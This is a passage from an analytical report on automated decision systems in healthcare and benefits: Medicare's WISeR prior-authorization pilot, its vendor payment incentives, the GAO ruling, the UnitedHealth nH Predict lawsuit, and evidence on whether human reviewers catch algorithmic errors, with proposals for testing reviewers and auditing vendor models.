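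If Virtix approves a request under either of the first two options, Noridian generally pays, provided the doctor bills correctly. If Virtix refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also give the injection anyway and submit a claim, but Noridian will deny it. Under the third option, Noridian pays or denies the claim based on Virtix's decision.

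CMS's notice, as quoted by GAO, states that after a refusal the contractor "will deny the claim". National Law Review wrote that the contractor "may then choose to approve or deny" it, but CMS's own notice is better evidence. All three options therefore lead to Virtix, and Noridian has no discretion to decide whether the injection was necessary.

A formal appeal can begin only after Noridian denies a claim, so somebody must first provide the treatment and risk not being paid. If Virtix refuses the injection and the patient goes home without it, she has no denied claim to appeal, though her doctor can still resubmit the request.

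### What a vendor earns by refusing

CMS pays each vendor a percentage of the spending that the vendor averts, calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a CMS fact sheet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, puts the vendors' share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS adjusts the payment for quality, including speed and accuracy, but poor scores reduce it by only 5–10%, as EFF (2026) found in the agency's reporting guide. A vendor earns nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal.

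An illustration with invented numbers shows how these terms interact. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 and the vendor's share is 10%, or $200. The request meets Medicare's rules, so the vendor ought to approve it, but approving earns nothing. Refusing costs the vendor an extra $40 for a clinician's time. If the refusal leads to an appeal, the patient wins 80% of the time. The vendor's expected gain from wrongly refusing is then:

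$200 × (1 − chance of an appeal × 0.8) − $40

| Chance of an appeal | Chance the vendor loses its $200 | Expected gain from a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $144 |
| 50% | 40% | $80 |
| 100% | 80% | $0 |

The wrongful refusal earns the vendor more than the approval would unless every patient appeals. Losing the payment on appeal is a weak deterrent because the vendor gives up only money it would never have earned by approving. A fine for each reversal would work better, but the amount needed to cancel the gain depends on how many patients appeal: $1,800 if one in ten does, and $200 if half do.

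The quality adjustment does little to change this. A vendor with 10,000 refusals that stand would earn $2 million. If it added 2,000 wrongful refusals that nobody challenged, and its quality score fell so far that CMS cut its pay by 10%, it would earn $2.16 million. After paying $80,000 for the extra clinician time, it would still gain $80,000.

Resubmission is probably the stronger safeguard, because the vendor has to pay for each new review. Suppose doctors resubmit 60% of the wrongly refused requests, and the vendor then approves them at a cost of $30 per review. If one in ten of the remaining patients appeals, the vendor's expected gain from a wrongful refusal falls from $144 to about $16. The vendor loses money on wrongful refusals if slightly more than two-thirds are resubmitted and approved. But this protection depends on doctors spending unpaid time on paperwork while patients wait.

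The example considers only one incentive, but a real vendor also has reasons to be careful. CMS can remove a vendor that is often wrong, the first agreements last only three years, and the clinicians who sign refusals have professional licences to protect. The doctor also has a financial interest, since she earns money by giving the injection.

Medicare has paid reviewers by results before. Its Recovery Auditors keep a share of the overpayments they recover, but they review claims only after Medicare has paid, so a mistake costs a doctor or hospital money. A mistake in WISeR can stop a patient from ever getting the treatment.

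### GAO's finding on who decides

In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the notice that launched WISeR to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both chambers and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress can then use a fast procedure to reject it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had not sent the notice because the department regarded it as guidance. On 12 May 2026 GAO disagreed, as it had in earlier cases about the department's guidance documents.

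The main dispute was over an exception to the Act. An agency need not submit a rule about its own procedures if the rule does not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. The department argued that WISeR did not change anyone's rights because it left the requirements for eligibility, coverage and payment as they were.

GAO replied that changing who decides can affect people's rights even if the criteria stay the same. It relied on *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*, a 1982 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Some home health agencies had been able to send their Medicare claims either to the Secretary of Health and Human Services or to a private intermediary, until the Secretary told them to use intermediaries for everything. The court held that this substantially affected the agencies because they lost their right to deal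 directly with the Secretary. In 2000 the same court said the crucial element of that case was "which staffers have decision-making authority".

GAO concluded that the WISeR notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional claims contractors to the vendors. The contractors still formally approve and deny claims, but the vendors' determinations bind them. GAO also thought the transfer could change results, because the vendors review claims with new technology and earn more when Medicare pays less. It cited the American Medical Association's warning that reviewers paid this way might refuse necessary care to save money.

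The department had also called participation voluntary. It is voluntary for the vendors, which applied to take part, but doctors in the six states must either ask the vendor for approval first or have the vendor review the claim afterwards.

The 1982 case is an imperfect match because the home health agencies lost access to a government official, whereas WISeR moved decisions from one set of private companies to another. CMS had contracted out routine claims decisions decades earlier. WISeR mostly changes how the deciding company works and what it earns, and GAO's argument is stronger because it rests on those changes as well as on the transfer itself.

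Even so, the precedent provides a simpler test than some others that courts have used. In the SCHUFA case, the European court had to ask how strongly lenders relied on a score, which is hard to prove. In WISeR, the published procedure shows how strongly the contractors rely on the vendor, so nobody needs to study their habits.

To set the pilot up this way, CMS also had to waive Medicare provisions that could be read as restricting who may carry out prior authorization. The law on testing new payment models lets the department waive certain Medicare requirements. Existing law may therefore have protected against the transfer until CMS issued the waiver.

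GAO's decision addressed only whether CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress. It did not find that any vendor had wrongly refused a claim. GAO looked at what the notice could do rather than what it had done, since Congress is supposed to receive a rule before anyone knows its effects. GAO wrote that the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage decisions was unclear. The decision did not stop the pilot, but it allowed Congress to vote to repeal it.

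### Backlogs and missing letters

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit EFF filed in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September. It released over 800 more on 27 October, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

CMS expected vendors to answer requests within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

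- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, according to information that CMS received in February. It replied that it had joined about a month after the others, that the faults were technical, and that they had not affected its clinical reviews. It said it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February.
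- Virtix, in Washington, drew complaints about blank or incomplete letters. CMS also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the pilot's guidance.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline of 5 February for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.

The October release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix too, because Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

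CMS was supervising its vendors and had leverage because it controlled their pay. But most of its complaints were about late decisions, missing letters and a portal that did not work. An agency can find these problems by checking dates and counting letters, but a clinician has to review the patient's records to find out whether a refusal was correct. By Hanson's account, only one of CMS's four letters to vendors, the one to Virtix, questioned the pattern of the decisions.

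The records also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its system would lack some functions and had not been fully tested. The company had run out of time, partly because requirements kept changing. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready, and called this "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start.

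In effect, Innovaccer was planning to suspend medical review of these requests in Ohio. The plan favoured patients and went against the company's financial interest, because a vendor that approves everything averts no spending. Greed alone therefore does not easily explain the vendors' conduct. The plan also shows that a vendor can determine outcomes without refusing anyone. It did not spare patients from delays, however. In a March survey about Innovaccer, doctors still complained of waiting weeks for answers.

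### Why denial rates are hard to compare

Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* (Madley and Wolf, 2026) reports an approval rate of 47% in Washington up to 30 March. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited by the Medicare Policy Initiative. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%.

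These rates do not show which vendor was right, because the mix of services and the local coverage rules differ between states. A vendor may also refuse a treatment that Medicare covers because the doctor left out a document. Even a careful reviewer would probably refuse a larger share of requests in WISeR than in Medicare Advantage, because CMS chose the WISeR services for suspected waste, while Medicare Advantage plans require approval for many routine services.

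Arizona and Washington would make a fairer comparison. Noridian handles claims in both states, according to the health-data industry group WEDI (2025), so the same local rules should largely apply. If Virtix refused far more injections than Zyter did for patients with similar records, the difference would probably come from the vendors. CMS could make this comparison with data it already requires the vendors to report.

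### Palantir and the Arizona consortium

In Arizona, it is unclear which company's work leads to a refusal. Noridian's *WISeR Model*, a guide for doctors, directs them to Zyter. But Madley and Wolf report, based on the records EFF obtained, that Zyter operates through a consortium of four companies, including Palantir, a data-analysis company. Madley runs the Center for Health & Democracy, which wants to end WISeR.

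When a claim is refused in Arizona, CMS has set the terms, Zyter has made the finding, partly using what other companies supply, and Noridian, which is bound by that finding, has denied the claim. A wrong finding could result from a missing record, a badly set threshold, a faulty model or a clinician's mistake, and each could originate in a different company.

Palantir's role in Arizona matters more than its membership of the consortium, which doesn't establish what that role is. Companies applying to join WISeR told CMS that insurers including Aetna, Cigna and Humana already used Palantir's products, among other things for "secure data integration and decision support". Data integration brings a patient's records together. It can cause a wrong refusal if a scan goes missing, but it doesn't involve judging whether the patient needs treatment. Decision support may involve that judgment. If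 Palantir provides only data integration in Arizona, its part in the decisions is fairly small.

The insurers reportedly use the same products, which raises the possibility of shared-model risk, since a patient who moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan might face similar software. But companies can run different models on the same data platform, so having a common platform supplier is only a reason to ask whether they also share models.

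CMS could deal with much of this in its vendor agreements. It could require each vendor to name every company whose software affects a finding and to log, for each refusal, the model and version, the records it used and the clinician who signed. An Arizona patient, who in February might not even have received a letter, could then at least direct a complaint to the right place.

### The agency's defence

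CMS says that a licensed clinician makes the final decision on every refusal, that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, and that doctors and patients keep their right to appeal.

The first of these protects patients because software may approve a request without a clinician but may not refuse one. The Texas figures suggest that physician review can matter. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and physicians then approved 22 of those, though some of the 22 may have succeeded because the requesting doctor sent more documents. How reliably clinicians depart from a recommendation is a separate question, which is at issue in the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that Medicare Advantage insurers have used to predict how long patients need care after leaving hospital.

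But even when the clinician is very independent, the vendor still makes the final decision, not Medicare. She reviews the request as part of the vendor's process, and her finding becomes the vendor's, which the claims contractor must follow. Human review in WISeR affects whether a person or a program makes that decision for the vendor.

The coverage rules are unchanged, and this helps CMS's case more than its critics tend to acknowledge. When reviewers read fewer than 1% of claims, Medicare must have paid for some treatments that its own rules exclude. Even a perfectly accurate vendor would refuse some of these, so critics can't count every such refusal as a harm. But the rules require a judgment about whether a treatment is medically necessary, and two reviewers can disagree after reading the same rule and records. The same rules can therefore produce different results when a different company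 applies them for different pay.

The right of appeal is the weakest of the three because it generally comes after treatment. It protects a hospital that can afford to treat first and appeal later better than it protects a patient whose doctor won't treat them without approval.

### What is known about harm

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from 2024 to June 2026 in the six pilot states with those in the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services combined (Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026)). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

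Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The figures also combine several possible causes. Vendors refused some requests, some doctors probably stopped recommending treatments that had become a nuisance to arrange, and backlogs delayed other treatments until later months. The narrowing gap fits with backlogs playing a part, though doctors may also have learned what the vendors wanted. Separate results for Ohio would help distinguish these causes. If Innovaccer did approve everything there for a time, any fall in that period could not have come from refusals, and would show how much the paperwork and waiting discouraged treatment.

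The evidence of delay is more direct. In an April survey of three Washington hospital systems with 16 locations, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. In the Ohio survey, one doctor described patients calling in tears from pain while they waited. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports similar complaints, including that the pilot was "horrendous".

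The people who answer such surveys are probably those with the most to complain about, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay for a procedure, so their accounts can't establish how common the harm was. They are still good evidence that it happened, since an unanswered request leaves a patient in pain whether or not the treatment would eventually have qualified. The waiting times they report also match those in CMS's letters to the vendors.

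Nobody has published a count of wrongful refusals. The CMS letters that EFF obtained do not track individual patients. EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy or bias. Its list of the main records released so far includes audit procedures and quality metrics but no such test results. In June 2026 a group of lawmakers complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene (2026)).

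CMS could estimate fairly cheaply how often each vendor's refusals are wrong. It could draw 500 refusals at random from each vendor and have clinicians with no stake in the savings review them without seeing the vendor's finding. If the clinicians would have approved 50 of a vendor's 500 refusals, about 10% of that vendor's refusals were probably wrong, give or take three percentage points. Reviewing a sample of approvals as well would show how much waste the vendors let through. CMS could also use the method from its ambulance evaluation to compare patients' hospital stays, emergency visits and deaths.

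### The votes in Congress

In 2025, before WISeR started, the House Appropriations Committee voted to withhold its funding, but the final spending law left that provision out. After GAO's decision, Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers on 20 May 2026 to repeal the pilot. On 16 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up its resolution, Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

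Democrats and some Republicans opposed the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved another bill to bar federal funding for WISeR and any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue.

WISeR was therefore still running in early December 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so opponents may soon have another chance to cut off its funding. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possibilities. For some of these services, a patient could not safely wait even 72 hours, a deadline that several vendors missed.

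## Whether human reviewers overrule the system

Vendors and buyers of scoring systems usually defend them much as CMS defends WISeR, by saying that the software only recommends and a person decides. Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices wrong recommendations and overrides them by making a different decision.

### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker who has to check 60 proposed benefit refusals in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. To overrule the system when it is wrong, she needs enough time to read the file and information that did not come from the system, because a summary written by the software won't reveal that the software misread a payslip. She also has to be competent to judge the case unaided and have the authority to change the result. Disagreeing must not bring her more paperwork, lower performance ratings or a greater risk of losing her job than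 agreeing does. If one of these conditions is missing, the others can fail to protect against wrong decisions. A doctor with an hour per file and the full records may still go along with the system if her manager counts overrides against her.

Laws and official guidance seldom require all this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and 14 stress that staff keep their discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely. Between them, these seven suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information. They don't address whether reviewers have enough time or face penalties for disagreeing.

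Green doubted that even the strictest of these policies would work, because most of the research he reviewed found that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did depart from risk scores, but their overrides were not always improvements. They often detained defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also argued that promising human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

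### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored the risk that a child would be removed from home at 18 or more, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

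A fault in the software fed wrong inputs into some scores, such as a zero where the county's records showed something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch. Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

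Staff still investigated most of the wrongly marked families. They would have investigated many of them anyway, since they investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the tool arrived, but nobody knows how many. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate of risk, though later visits do suggest that staff had good reasons to depart from the displayed score. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

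Allegheny's staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could draw on the call itself and the county's records, where the correct information was still visible. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, which made overriding harder, yet they closed about a third of the mandatory reports. The study is good evidence that trained people with independent information can overrule a wrong score, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who see only what the vendor's screen shows.

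### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It includes following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

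Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and asked them about matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Where experts doing their own work did show the bias, it was much weaker. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for professionals, but a contractor's reviewer with a daily quota may behave more like a hurried online worker than a hospital specialist.

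Two recent experiments with pathologists show how widely results can differ even among experts. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting an error, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is the better measure of whether experts resist bad advice. Overall, the AI improved the pathologists' diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

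The results in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were less favourable. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Experts gave up a correct answer in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, and the difference between the two experiments may partly reflect the quality of the AI. The lung model was wrong in 2.3% of observations, while the second system must have been wrong in at least 6.8% of assessments, because experts followed it to a wrong answer in 38 of 560.

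In trials with language models, reviewers also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, summarises three of these trials. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026 Everett and colleagues compared doctors who used the AI as a first opinion with those who used it as a second. Both groups beat doctors who had only conventional resources, but working with the AI did not automatically give better results than the AI alone. GPT-4 is long out of date, and reviewers would find it even harder, on average, to improve on a better model. Another study states the trade-off in its title,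 *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

The evidence is mixed at best for vendors' frequent suggestion that explanations will solve this. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A link to the page of the medical record behind a recommendation should therefore help more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning, which the reviewer would have to investigate from scratch.

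### nH Predict and the 1% target

In most of these experiments, the participants lost nothing by disagreeing. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns reviewers who allegedly did.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, which ran his Medicare Advantage plan, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). In November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care for patients leaving hospital. They allege that a naviHealth tool, nH Predict, replaced doctors' judgment. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with 6 million patient records to forecast the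 care they will need and when they will go home (ThinkAdvisor, *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials*, 2023).

The plaintiffs' original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the forecast length, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth's internal documents showed such a target for 2023. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours, which left almost no room for judgment if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to the average across patients, an employee could still give someone an extra week, but other stays would have to be shorter than forecast to offset it.

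UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors. Only they can refuse care, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies. A spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, also called the tool "a guide" and said it does not determine coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI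 coverage denial case*.

If this account is right, nH Predict does not itself refuse coverage, but it can influence when a patient's case reaches someone who may. For example, a forecast of 17 days might lead the coordinator to schedule a review for day 17 instead of day 24. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target might also refer a doubtful case to the medical director instead of approving another week. The forecast mostly affects timing if the directors judge independently, but a director's signature is much weaker evidence of independent judgment if the directors' own ratings or pay depend on the length of stays.

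In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce evidence on whether human reviewers overrule the tool (*Order*, 2026). The company must provide documents going back to November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, as well as records of how its AI review board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. That seems sensible, because personnel records might show whether doctors felt free to disagree, which code cannot. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer adopted naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase cannot be attributed to the forecasts alone.

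This is an unusual example of possible vendor capture because UnitedHealth has owned naviHealth since 2020. Humana, a rival insurer that used the same tool, is closer to an ordinary buyer. A separate *Complaint* (2023) against Humana alleges that the company worked with naviHealth to set the same 1% target. If so, Humana helped make the forecast binding on its own staff, rather than losing control of these decisions through inattention.

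### The contested 90% figure

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Headlines about the case often present the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate.

If both numbers are accurate, then of every 100,000 patients refused care, 200 appeal and 180 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 refusals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The appeals can't narrow this range much, because people with strong cases or determined families are more likely to appeal, and some win by sending in records that the first reviewer never had. A reversal also doesn't establish that nH Predict was wrong, because the appeal is about the refusal, which UnitedHealth says a doctor made without the forecast.

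Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Potter writes that insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, and that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the time. Appeals therefore reversed about one refusal in ten. That is a worrying minimum for the error rate, and it suggests that the reviewers who signed the refusals missed many errors. But measuring the error rate reliably would require a random sample of all refusals, as it would for WISeR's vendors.

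### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he kept those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company did what it promised. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised review.

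No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's care. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents people from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and an expected trial-ready date of December 2027. In September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and required both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines.

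The surviving claims give a buyer's promise of human review some legal force. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide whether signing a decision is enough for a doctor to have "made" it, or whether she must form her own view.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

An insurer in this position might want to show how often its doctors agree with the software. A high rate would not prove that the doctors are rubber-stamping decisions, as critics would claim, or that the software is good, as the insurer would claim.

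Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 recommendations, and their reviewers never overturn a correct one. At the first agency, the system is wrong 20 times and the reviewers catch every mistake. At the second, it is wrong 200 times and they catch 20. Both agencies report 20 overrides and an agreement rate of 98%, even though the second has made 180 wrong decisions and the first has made none.

A low agreement rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may be correcting a bad system or overruling a good one when it is right. To tell which, a buyer has to know which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't.

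### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A buyer can get round this by planting the errors itself. The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Three experienced caseworkers independently judge a set of closed files without seeing any recommendation. The buyer keeps 100 files on which all three agree. It attaches a correct recommendation to 80 and a wrong one to the other 20, some too harsh and some too lenient. Twenty reviewers then each judge all 100 files. Each reviewer sees the recommendation for 40 of the files with a correct one and 10 of the files with a wrong one. The buyer varies which files these are, so that ten reviewers judge each file with its recommendation and ten judge it without.

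| | Errors without the recommendation | Errors with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a correct recommendation | 96 of 800 (12%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Files with a planted wrong recommendation | 24 of 200 (12%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

Working alone, the reviewers get 12% of the files wrong. A correct recommendation cuts this to 4%, and a wrong one raises it to 42%. The 30-point rise matters most because it measures how often a wrong recommendation changed the answer reviewers would otherwise have reached, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

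An agency can also use the test to judge whether review is worth having. If the real system is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers who use it will make errors in about 5.9% (4% of the 95 cases in every 100 where it is right, plus 42% of the five where it is wrong). That is half their error rate without the system, but higher than the system's error rate without them. For every 100 cases, the reviewers correct 2.9 of the system's mistakes and introduce 3.8 of their own. An agency might reasonably keep them anyway if the mistakes they correct are worse than the ones they introduce, for instance if they mostly reverse wrongful refusals and mostly err by paying slightly too much.

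The test has some weaknesses. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful. They may also be more alert when the system is wrong in a fifth of the files than when it is wrong in one in 100, which gives them little practice at noticing errors. The buyer could instead hide the planted files in ordinary work. If one file in 100 is planted and a reviewer handles 30 a day, she will need about 33 working days to see ten of them, and somebody has to intercept each one before a letter goes out. The panel can also be wrong, and keeping only the files on which it was unanimous makes the test easier than the reviewers' ordinary work.

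The test would take a modest amount of staff time for a large agency. At ten minutes a file, the 2,000 judgments take about 333 hours, plus the panel's time. Green wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to get public approval for that justification. A planted-error test would supply some of that evidence. His approach would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and an agency that has not yet bought the system could run the test only if the vendor lent it a working copy.

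### Remedies and their costs

Asking reviewers to judge the file before they see the system's output is the remedy with the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues still benefited from the AI when it gave the second opinion. It does not solve the problem entirely, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. But it leaves a record of the first judgment, so the buyer can see how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction.

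The drawback is time. If a full judgment takes 12 minutes and checking a recommendation takes five, an office with 1,000 files a week would need about 117 extra hours a week to judge every file in full. Judging a random fifth of the files in full would take about 23 extra hours. That would be enough to monitor the reviewers, but it would protect only the people whose files were chosen.

Buyers could also require reviewers to give written reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice, as it was for staff using SweetREX. Reviewers might write boilerplate, particularly when the software offers an explanation they can paste in. It would help to require each reason to include one fact from the original file that the system's summary did not mention. Even at two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 decisions a week would take about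 33 hours, so an agency might require them only when the decision goes against the person.

Staffing minimums address the most blatant failures. In a separate lawsuit, plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors could refuse claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, according to Potter, and nobody can read a medical record in that time. An insurer that refuses 100,000 claims a year and has a doctor spend 15 minutes on each would need about 16 full-time doctors, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. However, more time does not guarantee independence. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts gave up correct answers about as often without time pressure as with it. Staffing minimums also don't remove the incentive to agree with the system when a reviewer's bonus depends on it.

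Publishing override rates is the easiest of these measures, since most systems could log overrides automatically. The rate should appear separately for harsh and lenient recommendations, because reviewers who overturn only approvals do not protect applicants. The public would also need the results of a planted-error test to interpret the rate, as the example of the two invented agencies shows. Managers might start to aim for a respectable-looking rate, and staff might produce it by overturning correct recommendations. A sudden fall in the rate would still be worth investigating, because it could mean that the system had improved or that the reviewers had stopped reading the files.

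## Audits and disclosures when the vendor controls the model

An agency can plant errors to test whether its caseworkers catch them, but it usually needs the vendor's help to find errors in the model. The contract often limits what outsiders may see, and therefore which questions an auditor can answer.

### What each kind of access reveals

Documents such as the contract, the manual and the agency's written procedures can show who is supposed to decide. GAO relied on CMS's notice to conclude that WISeR had moved decisions to the vendors. But documents don't prove that staff follow those procedures or that the vendor's accuracy figures are right.

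An auditor can match the model's past outputs with the agency's final decisions to see how closely the decisions follow the scores. If the agency refused 196 of the 200 claims that scored above 70 and only 10 of the 800 that scored below, the score is settling most cases. The auditor can also use these records to compare groups of claimants. But the outputs don't show why one claimant scored 74, or what she would have scored with a different work history.

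An auditor can answer the second of those questions with test queries, for example by submitting the same claim with two different postcodes and comparing the scores. This works only if the vendor runs the test on the version the agency uses, and it finds only the problems somebody thought to look for.

An auditor who has the model and its data can recompute a score, which the teachers' expert in Houston could not do. The auditor can also see what the vendor trained the model to predict and whose records the vendor used to train it.

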